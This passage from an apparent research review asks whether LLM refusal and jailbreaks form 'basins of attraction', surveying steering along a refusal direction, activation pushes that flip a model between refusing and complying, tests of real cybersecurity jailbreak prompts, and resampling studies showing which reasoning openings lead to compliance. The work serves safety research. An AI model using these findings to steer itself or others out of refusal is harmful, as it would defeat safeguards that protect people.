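The argument doesn't apply to some ways of choosing tokens. Many services discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which sets their probabilities to exactly zero and may create sets of texts that the model can't leave. A model that always picks the most likely token has no randomness, so with a bounded context window it must eventually repeat a state and then repeat the same cycle forever. Such cycles are true attractors with true basins. A familiar example is a model stuck repeating one phrase.

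A model stops by producing a special end-of-text token, after which there is no next state. Since every text can reach this token, the chain is certain to end there eventually, and strictly speaking the end of the text is its only attractor. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a regime lasts until the answer ends. If the chance of switching regimes is $a$ per token and the chance of stopping is $e$, the answer switches before it stops with probability $a/(a+e)$. With $a = 0.001$, that is 33% for answers that average 500 tokens, but only 3% for refusals that average 30. The refusals would look about eleven times as stable only because they are shorter.

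### Conversation turns

In a conversation, the user adds new text at every turn, so the system is driven from outside, as the mouse's frontal cortex may be. Apparent recovery therefore calls for the same caution. If a model returns to refusing after a lapse, it may have done so because the user's next message was harmless.

To study the model by itself, a researcher has to fix or remove the user's input. They can replay the same list of messages after different conversation openings, or feed the model's output straight back to it, though then there is no longer a conversation. If the user adapts to the replies, the model and the user form a single system, and any basin is a property of that system. A jailbreak that a patient attacker achieves over ten turns might therefore reveal little about which basin the model would reach without the attacker.

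Dependence on history is also easier to find in a language model than in the one-variable example. Two conversations can end with the same message and get different replies, but the model processes the whole transcript of each, so its full input differs between them.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models take a few reasoning steps without writing anything. They feed an internal vector back in as the next input where a chain of thought would have a word. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, compared two methods of training such models, CODI and COCONUT, on 8,792 school maths problems. They measured whether each step was longer or shorter than the one before:

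$$\lambda(t) = \log\frac{\lVert z_{t+1}-z_t\rVert}{\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

Under CODI the steps kept getting shorter, which Duraipandian and colleagues describe as a stable attractor. Under COCONUT the length of the steps jumped in the middle, which they describe as an unstable, expanding system.

However, each model took only six latent steps, which gives four values of $\lambda$. Shrinking steps don't guarantee an end point either, because steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to an unlimited distance. Each new vector also joins the context, as words do, so the complete state keeps growing. It is fair to say that CODI contracts over six steps, but the data don't show that it has an attractor.

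### Looped models

A looped model applies one block of layers over and over to an internal state $z$, then turns the result into probabilities for the next token. With $x$ for the text and $r$ for the number of loops so far,

$$z^{r+1} = F(z^r; x).$$

This is the recurrent network's equation with the input held constant. The text doesn't change while the loop runs, the rule is the same every time, and a researcher can disturb $z$ and then let the loop run for as long as they like. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the same eigenvalue test as for recurrent networks. A fixed point is stable if the Jacobian's spectral radius there, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. A language model's Jacobian is too big to write down, but researchers can estimate its spectral radius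 by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Jacobian and rescaling each time, which turns the vector towards the direction that grows fastest.

The state covers every token position in the text. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat these positions separately, because each token can draw only on earlier ones. The earlier text therefore acts as an outside input to the current token's loop, and this input changes until the earlier positions settle. They prove that if those positions do settle, and the current token's update always shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed proportion, the token's state converges to the same fixed point from any starting state.

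A proof of this kind is useful to engineers, but it counts against the basin picture because a loop that always ends at one fixed point has a single basin. A jailbreak could then only make a landscape change, by altering $x$ and so moving the fixed point. A state push can matter only if the same text has at least two attractors. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, starts each loop from a random state, so a simple test is to run the same harmful request from many starts and see whether some settle on refusing and others on complying. The convergence experiments so far used maths problems, puzzles and ordinary text and did not include this test, though other researchers have studied attacks on models that reason in hidden states.

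### Which looped models settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on school maths problems and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to a looped design settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer in the block had its own fixed point. Once these models settled, the state after the first layer was the same on every loop but differed from the state after the second, so the state followed a closed path. A test for convergence therefore has to compare each layer's state with the same layer's state one loop earlier.

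Much of the difference seems to come from input injection, which means giving the model the text again on every loop. Without it, the text enters only through the starting state, so a loop that lost all information about that state would lose the question too. Blayney and colleagues built untrained models with and without injection. Every design without it was unstable, and most designs with it were stable, though Ouro's was not. In four trained models with injection, the matrix that carries the state from one loop to the next had a spectral radius between 0.24 and 0.52. That calculation ignores the nonlinear part of the block, and it is only a rough guide for Huginn, which also rescales its state.

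Tokens settle at different speeds. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a small model with eight loops on average and measured how much its output probabilities changed from one loop to the next. This measure fell from 0.39 at loop 2 to 0.0000085 at loop 16. At loop 8, about 10% of tokens were still moving. Blank spaces settled first and content words last. Huang, Shi and colleagues found similar variation in Huginn, where later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones.

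Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of tokens in the maths problems never settled to a fixed point and ended in something else, such as an orbit. With a long system prompt describing the model's character, the share rose to 0.14%. This is still tiny, but it shows that text alone can change the kind of motion as well as where it ends.

Training also affects how well a model handles extra loops. Huang, Shi and colleagues trained a model with five loops and then ran it for 64. The extra loops raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25% when training had calculated the weight updates through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had used only the last two.

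Ouro shows why a long run can mislead. It normally runs only four loops and rescales its state after each one. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, removed that rescaling from the larger of two Ouro models and gave it logic problems with two possible answers. Accuracy at four loops fell from 64% to zero, though the size of the state never much more than doubled. The output first spread across almost the whole vocabulary, and by loop 32 it had mostly settled on a single token that wasn't one of the two answers. Yet small models trained without the rescaling did at least as well as those trained with it. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether the model runs the same loop it was trained to run. A search for basins that runs a model far beyond its usual depth, or alters the loop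 to make it converge, may therefore find attractors that the model never approaches in normal use.

One common alteration is damping, which moves the state only part of the way at each loop. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, use it to stop a model from circling a fixed point without reaching it. For example, the rule $z \to -1.2z$ overshoots zero by more each time. Moving only half of the way gives $z \to -0.1z$, which brings the state ten times closer to zero at each loop. Damping leaves the fixed point at zero but turns it from a repeller into an attractor. The saddle in the two-number network would remain a saddle under the same damping, because its eigenvalue of 1.18 would only fall to 1.09, which is still above 1.

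### Training for attractors, and wrong answers that are stable

Several groups have trained looped models to settle on purpose, and accuracy usually rose.

| Study | Change in training | Task | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Penalty on the spectral radius, varied number of loops | Five maths tests, 4 loops | 70.5% | 74.2% |
| | | Same tests, 8 loops | 53.0% | 65.6% |
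| Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners* | Random starting states, added noise | Hard Sudoku | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| | | Mazes | 44.9% | 82.2% |
| Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models* | Practice on the model's own earlier guesses | Hard Sudoku | 32.6% | 99.2% |
| | | Mazes | 96.2% | 98.0% |

The first study fine-tuned Ouro, and even the improved version performed worse with eight loops than with four. The other two studies trained small networks, each for a single kind of puzzle. These networks are less like a chatbot, but they provide more evidence about basins.

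Huang, Geng and Kolter ran their model on each puzzle from 512 random starting states. Some puzzles had one broad basin around the correct solution. Others had a correct attractor that few starts reached, or no correct attractor at all. A fourth group had both correct and wrong attractors, and the starting state determined which one the model reached. The jailbreak hypothesis requires a similar case, in which a model with the same weights and the same input can end up either refusing or complying. More loops help when the state is already in the right basin, and restarts help when it isn't. Raising the number of loops from 16 to 64 increased Sudoku accuracy from 86.4% to 93.0%, and 128 restarts increased it to 99.8%.

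Wrong attractors can be as stable as correct ones. Helbling and colleagues found that, before they changed the training, extra steps made their model's Sudoku answers steadier and more confident while the error grew. How close a state was to stopping predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance. After the change, it became a strong sign of correctness. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) tested an older maze-solving network on mazes with three ways out of the starting cell, although its training mazes had only one. Between steps 4,900 and 5,000, it held the same wrong answer on 57.9% of the mazes and the same right answer on 25.3%. Settling shows that a state is stable, but whether it is the state the designers wanted depends on training. The wrong answers were most common on inputs unlike the training examples, as many jailbreak prompts presumably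 are.

Inui and colleagues also found that the state of the released model from *Equilibrium Reasoners* was still moving at the end of 4.1% of Sudoku runs and 14.7% of maze runs. In one maze the state followed a loop, and the model's answer was right on one part of the loop and wrong on another. They addressed this by averaging the outputs along the path. This works because a moving state can still have a fixed distribution. For example, a state that keeps alternating between two points always spends half its time at each. In some models trained with this averaging, the state kept moving in about half of all runs, but the answer stayed steady and correct in more than 97% of those runs. Steady behaviour therefore doesn't require a resting state, and a search for fixed points alone could miss a basin whose attractor is a cycle or something more complicated.

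Even a looped model writes its answer one token at a time. Huginn starts its loop from a new random state for each token, so a disturbance inside one loop affects later tokens only through the token it helped choose and the stored vectors that later positions attend to. A basin within the loop would explain how the model settles on its next token, but explaining why a jailbroken answer stays jailbroken for two pages also requires looking at how the state changes from token to token. The word "basin" therefore has to be interpreted separately for the loop and for the sequence of tokens.

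| Time scale | State | Tools that apply | What "basin" can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Residual stream at every token position | Measuring contraction and expansion; moving activations and observing the output | A region that later layers squeeze together or turn into the same output |
| Generated tokens | All the text so far | Repeated sampling from the same beginning; switching rates and switching models fitted to a summary | A metastable regime that usually outlasts the answer |
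| Conversation turns | The transcript, plus the user if the user adapts | Replaying fixed messages after different beginnings | Conversations that lead to the same behaviour under a stated pattern of user messages |
| Latent reasoning steps | The text and all vectors so far | Step lengths; added noise | Contraction over a handful of steps |
| Loops before one token | The internal state, with the text held constant | Fixed-point search, eigenvalues, disturbances and random restarts | The strict meaning: all starting states that end at the same attractor |

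## Are there basins in a model's activations?

A trained transformer has only a few dozen layers in which to correct a disturbed activation, but those layers undo many small disturbances. Researchers measure this by changing a vector in the residual stream at an early layer, running the rest of the model, and comparing the result with an undisturbed run. Most of this work uses ordinary text and doesn't study refusal, but it bears on jailbreaks because refusal can hardly have its own basin if activations have no basins at all.

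### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the activation vector at the last token of a short text in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They rotated it towards a random direction, keeping its length the same, and recorded the model's probabilities for the next token. These barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with the same overall statistics as real activations, the probabilities began to change at once. Real activations therefore seem to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that the explanation may be trivial, since the model might behave oddly on vectors unlike any it normally computes.

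When an activation is moved gradually from one prompt's value to another's, the model's output usually changes abruptly partway. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* by moving the last token's activation between two prompts' values in 50 steps. For two unfinished sentences about a house, one stopping after "very" and the other after "in", the output stayed near the first sentence's, then jumped to the second's and stayed there. For two sentences that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", the output changed steadily, which suggests that both activations lay in the same stable region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and models with random weights showed almost none. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families,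 though not in Google's Gemma.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattened the plateaus a little more and made the cliff between them steeper. Holding the output of the attention blocks constant along the path left the plateaus intact, but doing the same to the feedforward blocks, the other part of each layer, removed them. Some pairs of prompts had no plateaus even without these interventions.

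Small shifts at each layer can add up to a steep cliff between two plateaus. Let $s$ be the position between two activations, from 0 to 1. Suppose each layer turns $s$ into $3s^2 - 2s^3$, which moves it slightly towards the nearer end. One layer moves 0.4 to 0.35 and 0.6 to 0.65. After five layers, 0.4 has become 0.03 and 0.6 has become 0.97. If this rule repeated forever, 0 and 1 would be attractors and 0.5 would be the basin boundary. But the curve after five layers would look the same even if the sixth layer moved everything back to the middle. So although we would expect to see a plateau inside a basin of attraction, a plateau can also form without one.

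### Why later layers might correct errors

One theory predicts plateaus from the way models store concepts. Models seem to represent far more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different concepts then overlap, so each active concept adds a little noise to the readings for others. To compute reliably, later layers would have to suppress faint signals spread over many directions while letting through a strong signal along one.

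Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models, including a version of Gemma, where they did find plateaus. They pushed early activations along directions for concepts such as gender or wealth, and along mixtures of two such directions, and measured the change near the end of the model. They described the response to a push $v$ as

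$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where each $f_i$ is a direction, $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it, and $F$ converts the total into a response. If $p$ is 2, spreading a push over two equally sensitive directions makes no difference. If $p$ is larger, a push concentrated in one direction has more effect.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured a median $p$ of 2.30 for directions they found by contrasting prompts, compared with about 2.0 for random directions and other controls. The difference held up in all six models, but it is small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only 5% larger than a push along one of them to leave the plateau (the ratio is $2^{1/2-1/p}$). In a toy network whose true concept directions were known, $p$ reached 3 to 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from those directions. The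 effect in language models may therefore be stronger than measured, since the directions found there are imperfect guesses. The researchers also accept that plateaus may have another cause, such as broad basins of attraction.

Neighbouring layers also partly cancel each other's contributions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next one adds. In five of seven model families, these additions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

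The next layer cancelled a small extra push almost completely along many of the main directions in a layer's contribution, but made it about 50% larger along others. Disturbances near a saddle point also shrink in some directions and grow in others. Patrawala and colleagues found that this behaviour develops during pretraining, before any safety training. They did not find it in GPT-2, which has clear plateaus, so correction by the next layer can't be the general cause of plateaus.

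A disturbance can also have effects that outlast it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector to one of ten sentences in a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and asked the model which sentence they had altered. The change along the added vector decayed exponentially over later layers, but when they added the vector at an early layer, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Attention had carried information about the disturbance to other token positions before it faded, so recovery along one direction doesn't show that the whole state has recovered.

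The same caution applies to a more direct search for attractors. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to a grid of other positions and tracked its path through the remaining layers. The stream recovered better from moves in the middle of the model than from moves at the first layer or near the end, which they compare to a "pseudo-attractor". But they tested only one prompt and tracked the path in only two of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

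### Stretching and squeezing a circle

Finlayson and colleagues mapped the surroundings of real activations more systematically. They start with an activation $x$ and a direction $u$ at right angles to it, and draw a circle around the origin that passes through $x$:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x\rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length 1. The point on the circle is the activation itself at $\theta = 0$ and its exact opposite at 180 degrees. Every point on the circle has the same length. This matters because in some models the layers have less influence on the direction of longer vectors, which a straight path would reach at its far end.

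They then pass every point on the circle through one or more layers, which turns the circle into another closed curve, $\eta(\theta)$. The speed $\lVert d\eta/d\theta\rVert$ measures how far the output moves for a small step around the circle. The layers leave neighbouring points closer together where the speed is low than where it is high. A basin in this sense is a dip in speed with a peak on either side. This definition is relative, so a region where the gaps between points widen by 10% would count as a basin if the gaps on either side widened by 50%, even though the points in it were not converging.

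The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. As controls, the researchers made synthetic activations. Some had realistic lengths but random directions, and others mixed coordinates from different real activations. The most realistic came from a Gaussian distribution, a many-dimensional bell curve, with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. If the mean and covariance alone made real activations look special, the Gaussian ones should have looked special too.

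The first difference was in length. The layers generally lengthened real activations a little, but many layers shortened the synthetic ones. To measure how well this separated the two groups, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen real activation would grow more than a randomly chosen synthetic one, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model moves the synthetic activations towards regions where real ones occur.

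The second difference was that two real activations had a peak in speed between them, which the researchers call a barrier, while two synthetic activations generally shared a single dip. The researchers measured this by drawing a circle through each pair and passing it through several layers. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs well in all three models they scored.

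| Model | Length growth, best layer | Length growth, weakest layer tested | Barrier, against Gaussian | Barrier, against mixed coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 | 0.986 |

The length scores in the table are for Gaussian activations. The researchers highlight a range of 0.965 to 0.997, but this comes from each model's best layer, and scores at the weakest layers were little better than guessing. The barrier scores, from 0.938 to 0.996, are more relevant to basins. They depend on passing the circle through several layers, since the speed around an activation after one layer did not distinguish real from synthetic. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) had earlier found something similar in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*.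 They built artificial activations from features that a separate network had extracted from GPT-2, and these had no plateaus like those around real activations.

All this is good evidence that the layers treat real activations differently from close imitations, but weaker evidence for basins of attraction. A circle through the two attractors of the two-number network described earlier would show the same dips and barrier. But a few layers could also produce this pattern by temporarily stretching the space between two activations, with later layers reversing the effect.

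The barriers also appeared between randomly chosen texts. A barrier between a refusal and a compliant response would therefore prove little, because the two texts would differ in many other ways. The more useful test is to change only how strongly an activation points towards refusal.

### The refusal direction

Refusal corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in chat models, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) describe in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Steering a model along this direction can make it refuse a harmless request on ethical grounds. Later research suggests there may be several such directions.

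The existence of a refusal direction doesn't imply two basins. A model could refuse whenever its activations pass some cut-off along that direction, with no barrier at the cut-off, as with the line attractor described earlier. Researchers have to take measurements along the direction to find out whether there is a barrier.

Finlayson and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct two requests, one asking why the sky is blue and the other how to poison someone. At each token of the responses, they mapped how much the layers stretched the space along the refusal direction and one random direction. The activations of the compliant answer lay in a basin on the compliance side, and many of the maps had a second, shallower basin on the refusal side. For the refusal, many maps had a deep basin around the activation and a shallow one towards compliance.

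The demonstration described earlier used the harmless question and moved the first token's activation to the low-speed point in the refusal basin. This single push was enough to make the model refuse, though it was stronger than the pushes that refusal steering normally applies at every token of the request and the response.

This demonstration is limited to a few illustrated responses, with no success rate over a large set of requests. A jailbreak also has to move the model out of refusal, which may be much harder than moving it in. A stronger test would compare pushes that end just short of the barrier with pushes that end just beyond it.

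The deeper basin was generally the one the response already occupied. After a push to the state at the first token, the maps for later tokens looked different from those of the undisturbed answer, so the push changed the landscape as well as the state.

### A larger test with languages

The same paper has a much larger experiment on switching languages. The results are easy to score because English, Greek and Chinese use different scripts. The researchers computed a steering vector from the difference between the average activations for English and Chinese Wikipedia text at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. On maps of layers 16 to 19, activations from the three languages fell into three separate basins, and the English basin was the largest. As the researchers moved an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one, the model's most likely next token changed from English to Chinese.

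If steering works by moving activations between basins, a push that is too weak or too strong should miss the target. Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the strength for each activation so that the activation would land at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. They compared this with the original vector, with one fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations, and with the ideal strength for each activation, found by checking the model's output. The test used 10,000 held-out English tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows how often the most likely next token was clearly Chinese and how often it was clearly not. Punctuation and other neutral tokens make up the rest.

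| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Other web pages: not Chinese | Other web pages: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Tuned fixed strength | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Aimed at the basin | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Ideal for each activation | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

Aiming at the basin worked better than using the tuned strength on both Wikipedia and the other web pages, and the differences were statistically significant. The paper's headline figures, a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens and a 4% increase in Chinese ones, are relative changes for the other web pages. For Wikipedia, the changes are about 6% and 1.5%. The basin method closed about 37% of the gap in non-Chinese tokens between the tuned strength and the ideal one on the other web pages, and about 9% on Wikipedia.

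This is the best evidence that the basins matter for what a model does, because the researchers used the map to predict where a push should land, and the prediction improved the output. It doesn't settle whether the basin was responsible. The comparison methods that could realistically be used applied the same strength to every activation, so some of the gain may come from adjusting the strength for each one. A useful control would also adjust the strength for each activation but without the speed measurements, for example by moving every activation to the average Chinese position along the steering direction. The scores also cover only the next token, so they don't show whether the model would keep writing Chinese after a single push.

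### Tests with real jailbreak prompts

Chia and Pan used actual jailbreak prompts, each combining a jailbreak attempt with a harmful question about cybersecurity. GPT-4o judged whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had complied, though its judgments of ambiguous answers sometimes varied. The "safe" group therefore consisted of failed jailbreaks rather than harmless prompts, which makes the comparison with successful jailbreaks more informative.

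Chia and Pan's classifier did better than the text-only control (69.4% against 56.4%), but the gap is hard to interpret because the text summary came from a separate, much smaller encoder. An 8-billion-parameter model probably captures more of a text's meaning than a small encoder does, whether or not it has a jailbreak state. The accuracy on held-out prompts is still a better guide than their plots of clearly separated clusters, because they used the labels to choose a projection that pulled the groups apart.

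*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) finds cleaner separation between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, even in models without safety training. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the two groups separate well does not necessarily cause the jailbreak. In a model that has never learned to refuse, the separation more likely reflects the wording of the prompts than a boundary between refusing and complying.

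Chia and Pan used a form of steering at one layer. For each of the 99 preselected prompts, they compared five disturbed runs with ten undisturbed ones. A prompt would pass their statistical test if, for example, the model complied in three of the disturbed runs and none of the undisturbed ones. Two disturbed runs would not have been enough, so the test may have missed some real effects. But the preselection favours prompts on which the model was already close to complying, so we can't infer from the nine that passed how often the steering would work on refused prompts in general.

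Shuffling the numbers in the steering vector produced no significant change on any of the nine prompts. This suggests that the direction of the push mattered as well as its size. But the result provides little evidence about attraction, because the experiment did not test whether activations return after a smaller push.

Experiments that push activations directly also don't show whether a prompt could have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions about how a model starts training, a steered activation almost certainly doesn't exactly match any activation that a prompt produces. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so they produce a finite set of points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost never gives exactly another point in the set.

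The proof concerns exact matches, so it doesn't rule out basins. A steered activation and a jailbreak prompt's activation could differ and still lie in the same basin. This has to be checked, and one way would be to map the refusal and compliance basins for a plain harmful request, then record whether successful jailbreaks put the model's activations on the compliance side and failed ones leave them on the refusal side.

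### From a few layers to a whole answer

Even a clear result of that kind would cover only a short part of the computation. The Llama language maps cover four of the model's 32 layers at a single token position, so they can't explain how a regime lasts for a whole answer, let alone for a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens. As in a looped model, a change to the activations at one token can affect later tokens only through the words already written or the stored vectors.

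In the refusal demonstration, the push could have worked through both the vectors it disturbed and the words the model then wrote. A researcher could separate these effects with two tests. The first would keep the disturbed vectors but replace the written opening with that of a normal answer. The second would keep the refusing words but recompute the vectors without the push. If the model went back to answering in the first test and kept refusing in the second, the words would be maintaining the refusal.

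## Does step-by-step reasoning settle into stable regimes?

A chain of thought gives a model hundreds or thousands of steps to settle into a stable regime, far more than its few dozen layers do. Because the growing text never repeats, researchers track a summary of it. Some record the model's activations at the end of each sentence. Others stop the reasoning partway, have the model finish it several times from that point, and count how often it refuses. If the reasoning has metastable regimes, this summary should stay steady for long stretches and return to its earlier value after small disturbances.

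### A switching model of sentences

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a switching linear model, in which a hidden label selects one of several linear rules at each step. They ran eight open models on maths and question-answering benchmarks and recorded the last layer's residual stream at the end of every sentence, which gave about 9,800 reasoning traces and 40,000 transitions from one sentence to the next. Each recorded vector has thousands of numbers, so they kept only the 40 directions along which the data varied most, which accounted for about half of the variance.

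They first tried one linear rule for every transition, which predicted 51% of the variation in the next state. Its errors fell into clusters instead of forming a single bell curve, which suggested that several rules were at work. Statistical criteria that penalise extra regimes favoured four. The resulting model is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\left(M_{z_t} V^\top h_t + b_{z_t}\right) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the state after sentence $t$, and $z_t$ is the label that selects $M$ and $b$. The matrix $V^\top$ reduces the state to 40 numbers, and $V$ maps the result back to the full dimension.

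Carson and Reisizadeh removed parts of the model one at a time and tested each version on held-out traces to see which parts mattered.

| Version | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| One linear rule, all dimensions | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each with a fixed step that ignores the current state | 0.35 |

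The paper's text gives the full model a score of 0.68 instead of 0.74, but either score is better than a single rule's. The regimes seem to be mostly specific to each language model. A version fitted to Llama-2-70B's maths traces scored 0.73 on more maths traces from Llama and 0.65 on Llama's answers to a different kind of question, but only 0.48 on maths traces from Mistral-7B.

Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes are phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together, and compare them to valleys in a landscape. The fit is weak evidence for valleys. The clusters were found in the single rule's errors, so they are kinds of step, whereas a basin would appear as a region where the state tends to stay. The researchers also discarded the smallest steps as jitter, but these are the only steps a state at rest takes. With about four transitions per trace,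 each regime was too brief to show whether it could last. Finally, in this basic kind of switching model, a push to the state doesn't change the regime.

### Traces with misinformation inserted

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to a jailbreak. Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT reasoned about twelve themes, including public health, conspiracy theories and financial myths. In some traces, the researchers inserted misleading text at set points, and in matching traces they asked only neutral questions. They collected about 3,000 traces of roughly 50 sentences each. After every sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and calculated a belief score,

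$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})},$$

which is 0 if the model firmly rejects the claim and 1 if it firmly accepts it.

The scores clustered near 0 and 1. The reasoning in each trace tended either to keep rejecting the claim or to shift sharply towards accepting it, sometimes after initially rejecting it. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore fitted three regimes: a factual one with scores below 0.2, a misinformed one with scores above 0.8, and a transitional one in between. The 40 directions they kept accounted for about 87% of the variance in this dataset.

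The fitted switching model predicted whether the final score would be above 0.5 with an accuracy of 0.88 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma. It did better than the alternatives on every figure the paper gives, but the size of its lead is unclear because the paper's table and text give different figures for them. The table lists accuracies of 0.55 and 0.52 for a single linear rule and 0.68 and 0.65 for a small recurrent network, while the text gives a range of 0.62 to 0.78. The figures for how well the linear rule predicted the next state also differ, at about 0.34 in the table and 0.45 in the text.

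Under the fitted rule, a trace that entered the misinformed regime moved towards even higher belief, and one in the factual regime stayed near rejection. This is the closest the paper comes to showing attraction. But the researchers defined the regimes partly by cut-offs on the belief score, and this score makes two clusters likely because it is an S-shaped function of the log-odds that the model gives to "True". If the log-odds rose steadily from −5 to 5 over a trace, with no regimes, the score would still be below 0.2 or above 0.8 72% of the time.

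It is also unclear whether the inserted text changed the landscape or pushed the state. In the fitted model, it raised the probability of entering the misinformed regime, which is a landscape change. But when the researchers simulated new traces, they represented the same text as a small displacement of the state, which is a state push. The simulated traces resembled the real ones, but that doesn't establish which description is right. And because the misleading text stayed in the context, a high score later in the trace may reflect its continuing influence. A better test of persistence would be to delete the inserted text, keep the sentences the model wrote after it, and check whether the belief survived.

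The experiment also looked at models accepting false claims, rather than complying with requests they would normally refuse. The models date from 2023 and 2024, before training for long reasoning became common.

### Resampling as a way to find the boundary

A more direct method works with the text itself. For any partial reasoning trace $s$, let

$$q(s) = P(\text{the final answer complies} \mid s).$$

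To estimate $q$, a researcher has the model finish the trace many times and counts how often it complies. Chemists call the same quantity the committor and use it to find the point where a reacting molecule becomes more likely to go forward than back. In a reasoning trace, the boundary lies where $q$ crosses one half. This boundary depends on what the model goes on to do, unlike a line between clusters of activations. It is also based on the complete state, which is the text so far.

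Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, applied this idea to refusal in four open reasoning models. They gave each model 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. The model produced five reasoning traces for each request and five final answers for each trace. An automated grader that didn't see the reasoning scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

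They then compared how much the scores varied across all answers to a request with how much they varied among answers that shared a trace. If one trace always led to refusal and another always to compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across the two traces and 0 within each. In all four models, fixing the trace reduced the variation substantially. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003, so this model's reasoning has almost completely determined whether it will refuse by the time it starts its answer.

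To find out where in the reasoning this happened, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests each for two of the models. They picked requests for which different traces led to different outcomes, but any single complete trace nearly always led to the same outcome. They cut each trace off after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut.

The outcome was often fixed after the first sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually over the whole trace. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies, which may explain the difference, but the two models also differ in size.

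The researchers then took five opening sentences with very similar meanings for one request and had the distilled Llama model continue from each 15 times. Average compliance ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 across the openings. A Qwen model distilled from the same teacher gave broadly similar results, though one opening scored 0.18 with Llama and 0.58 with Qwen.

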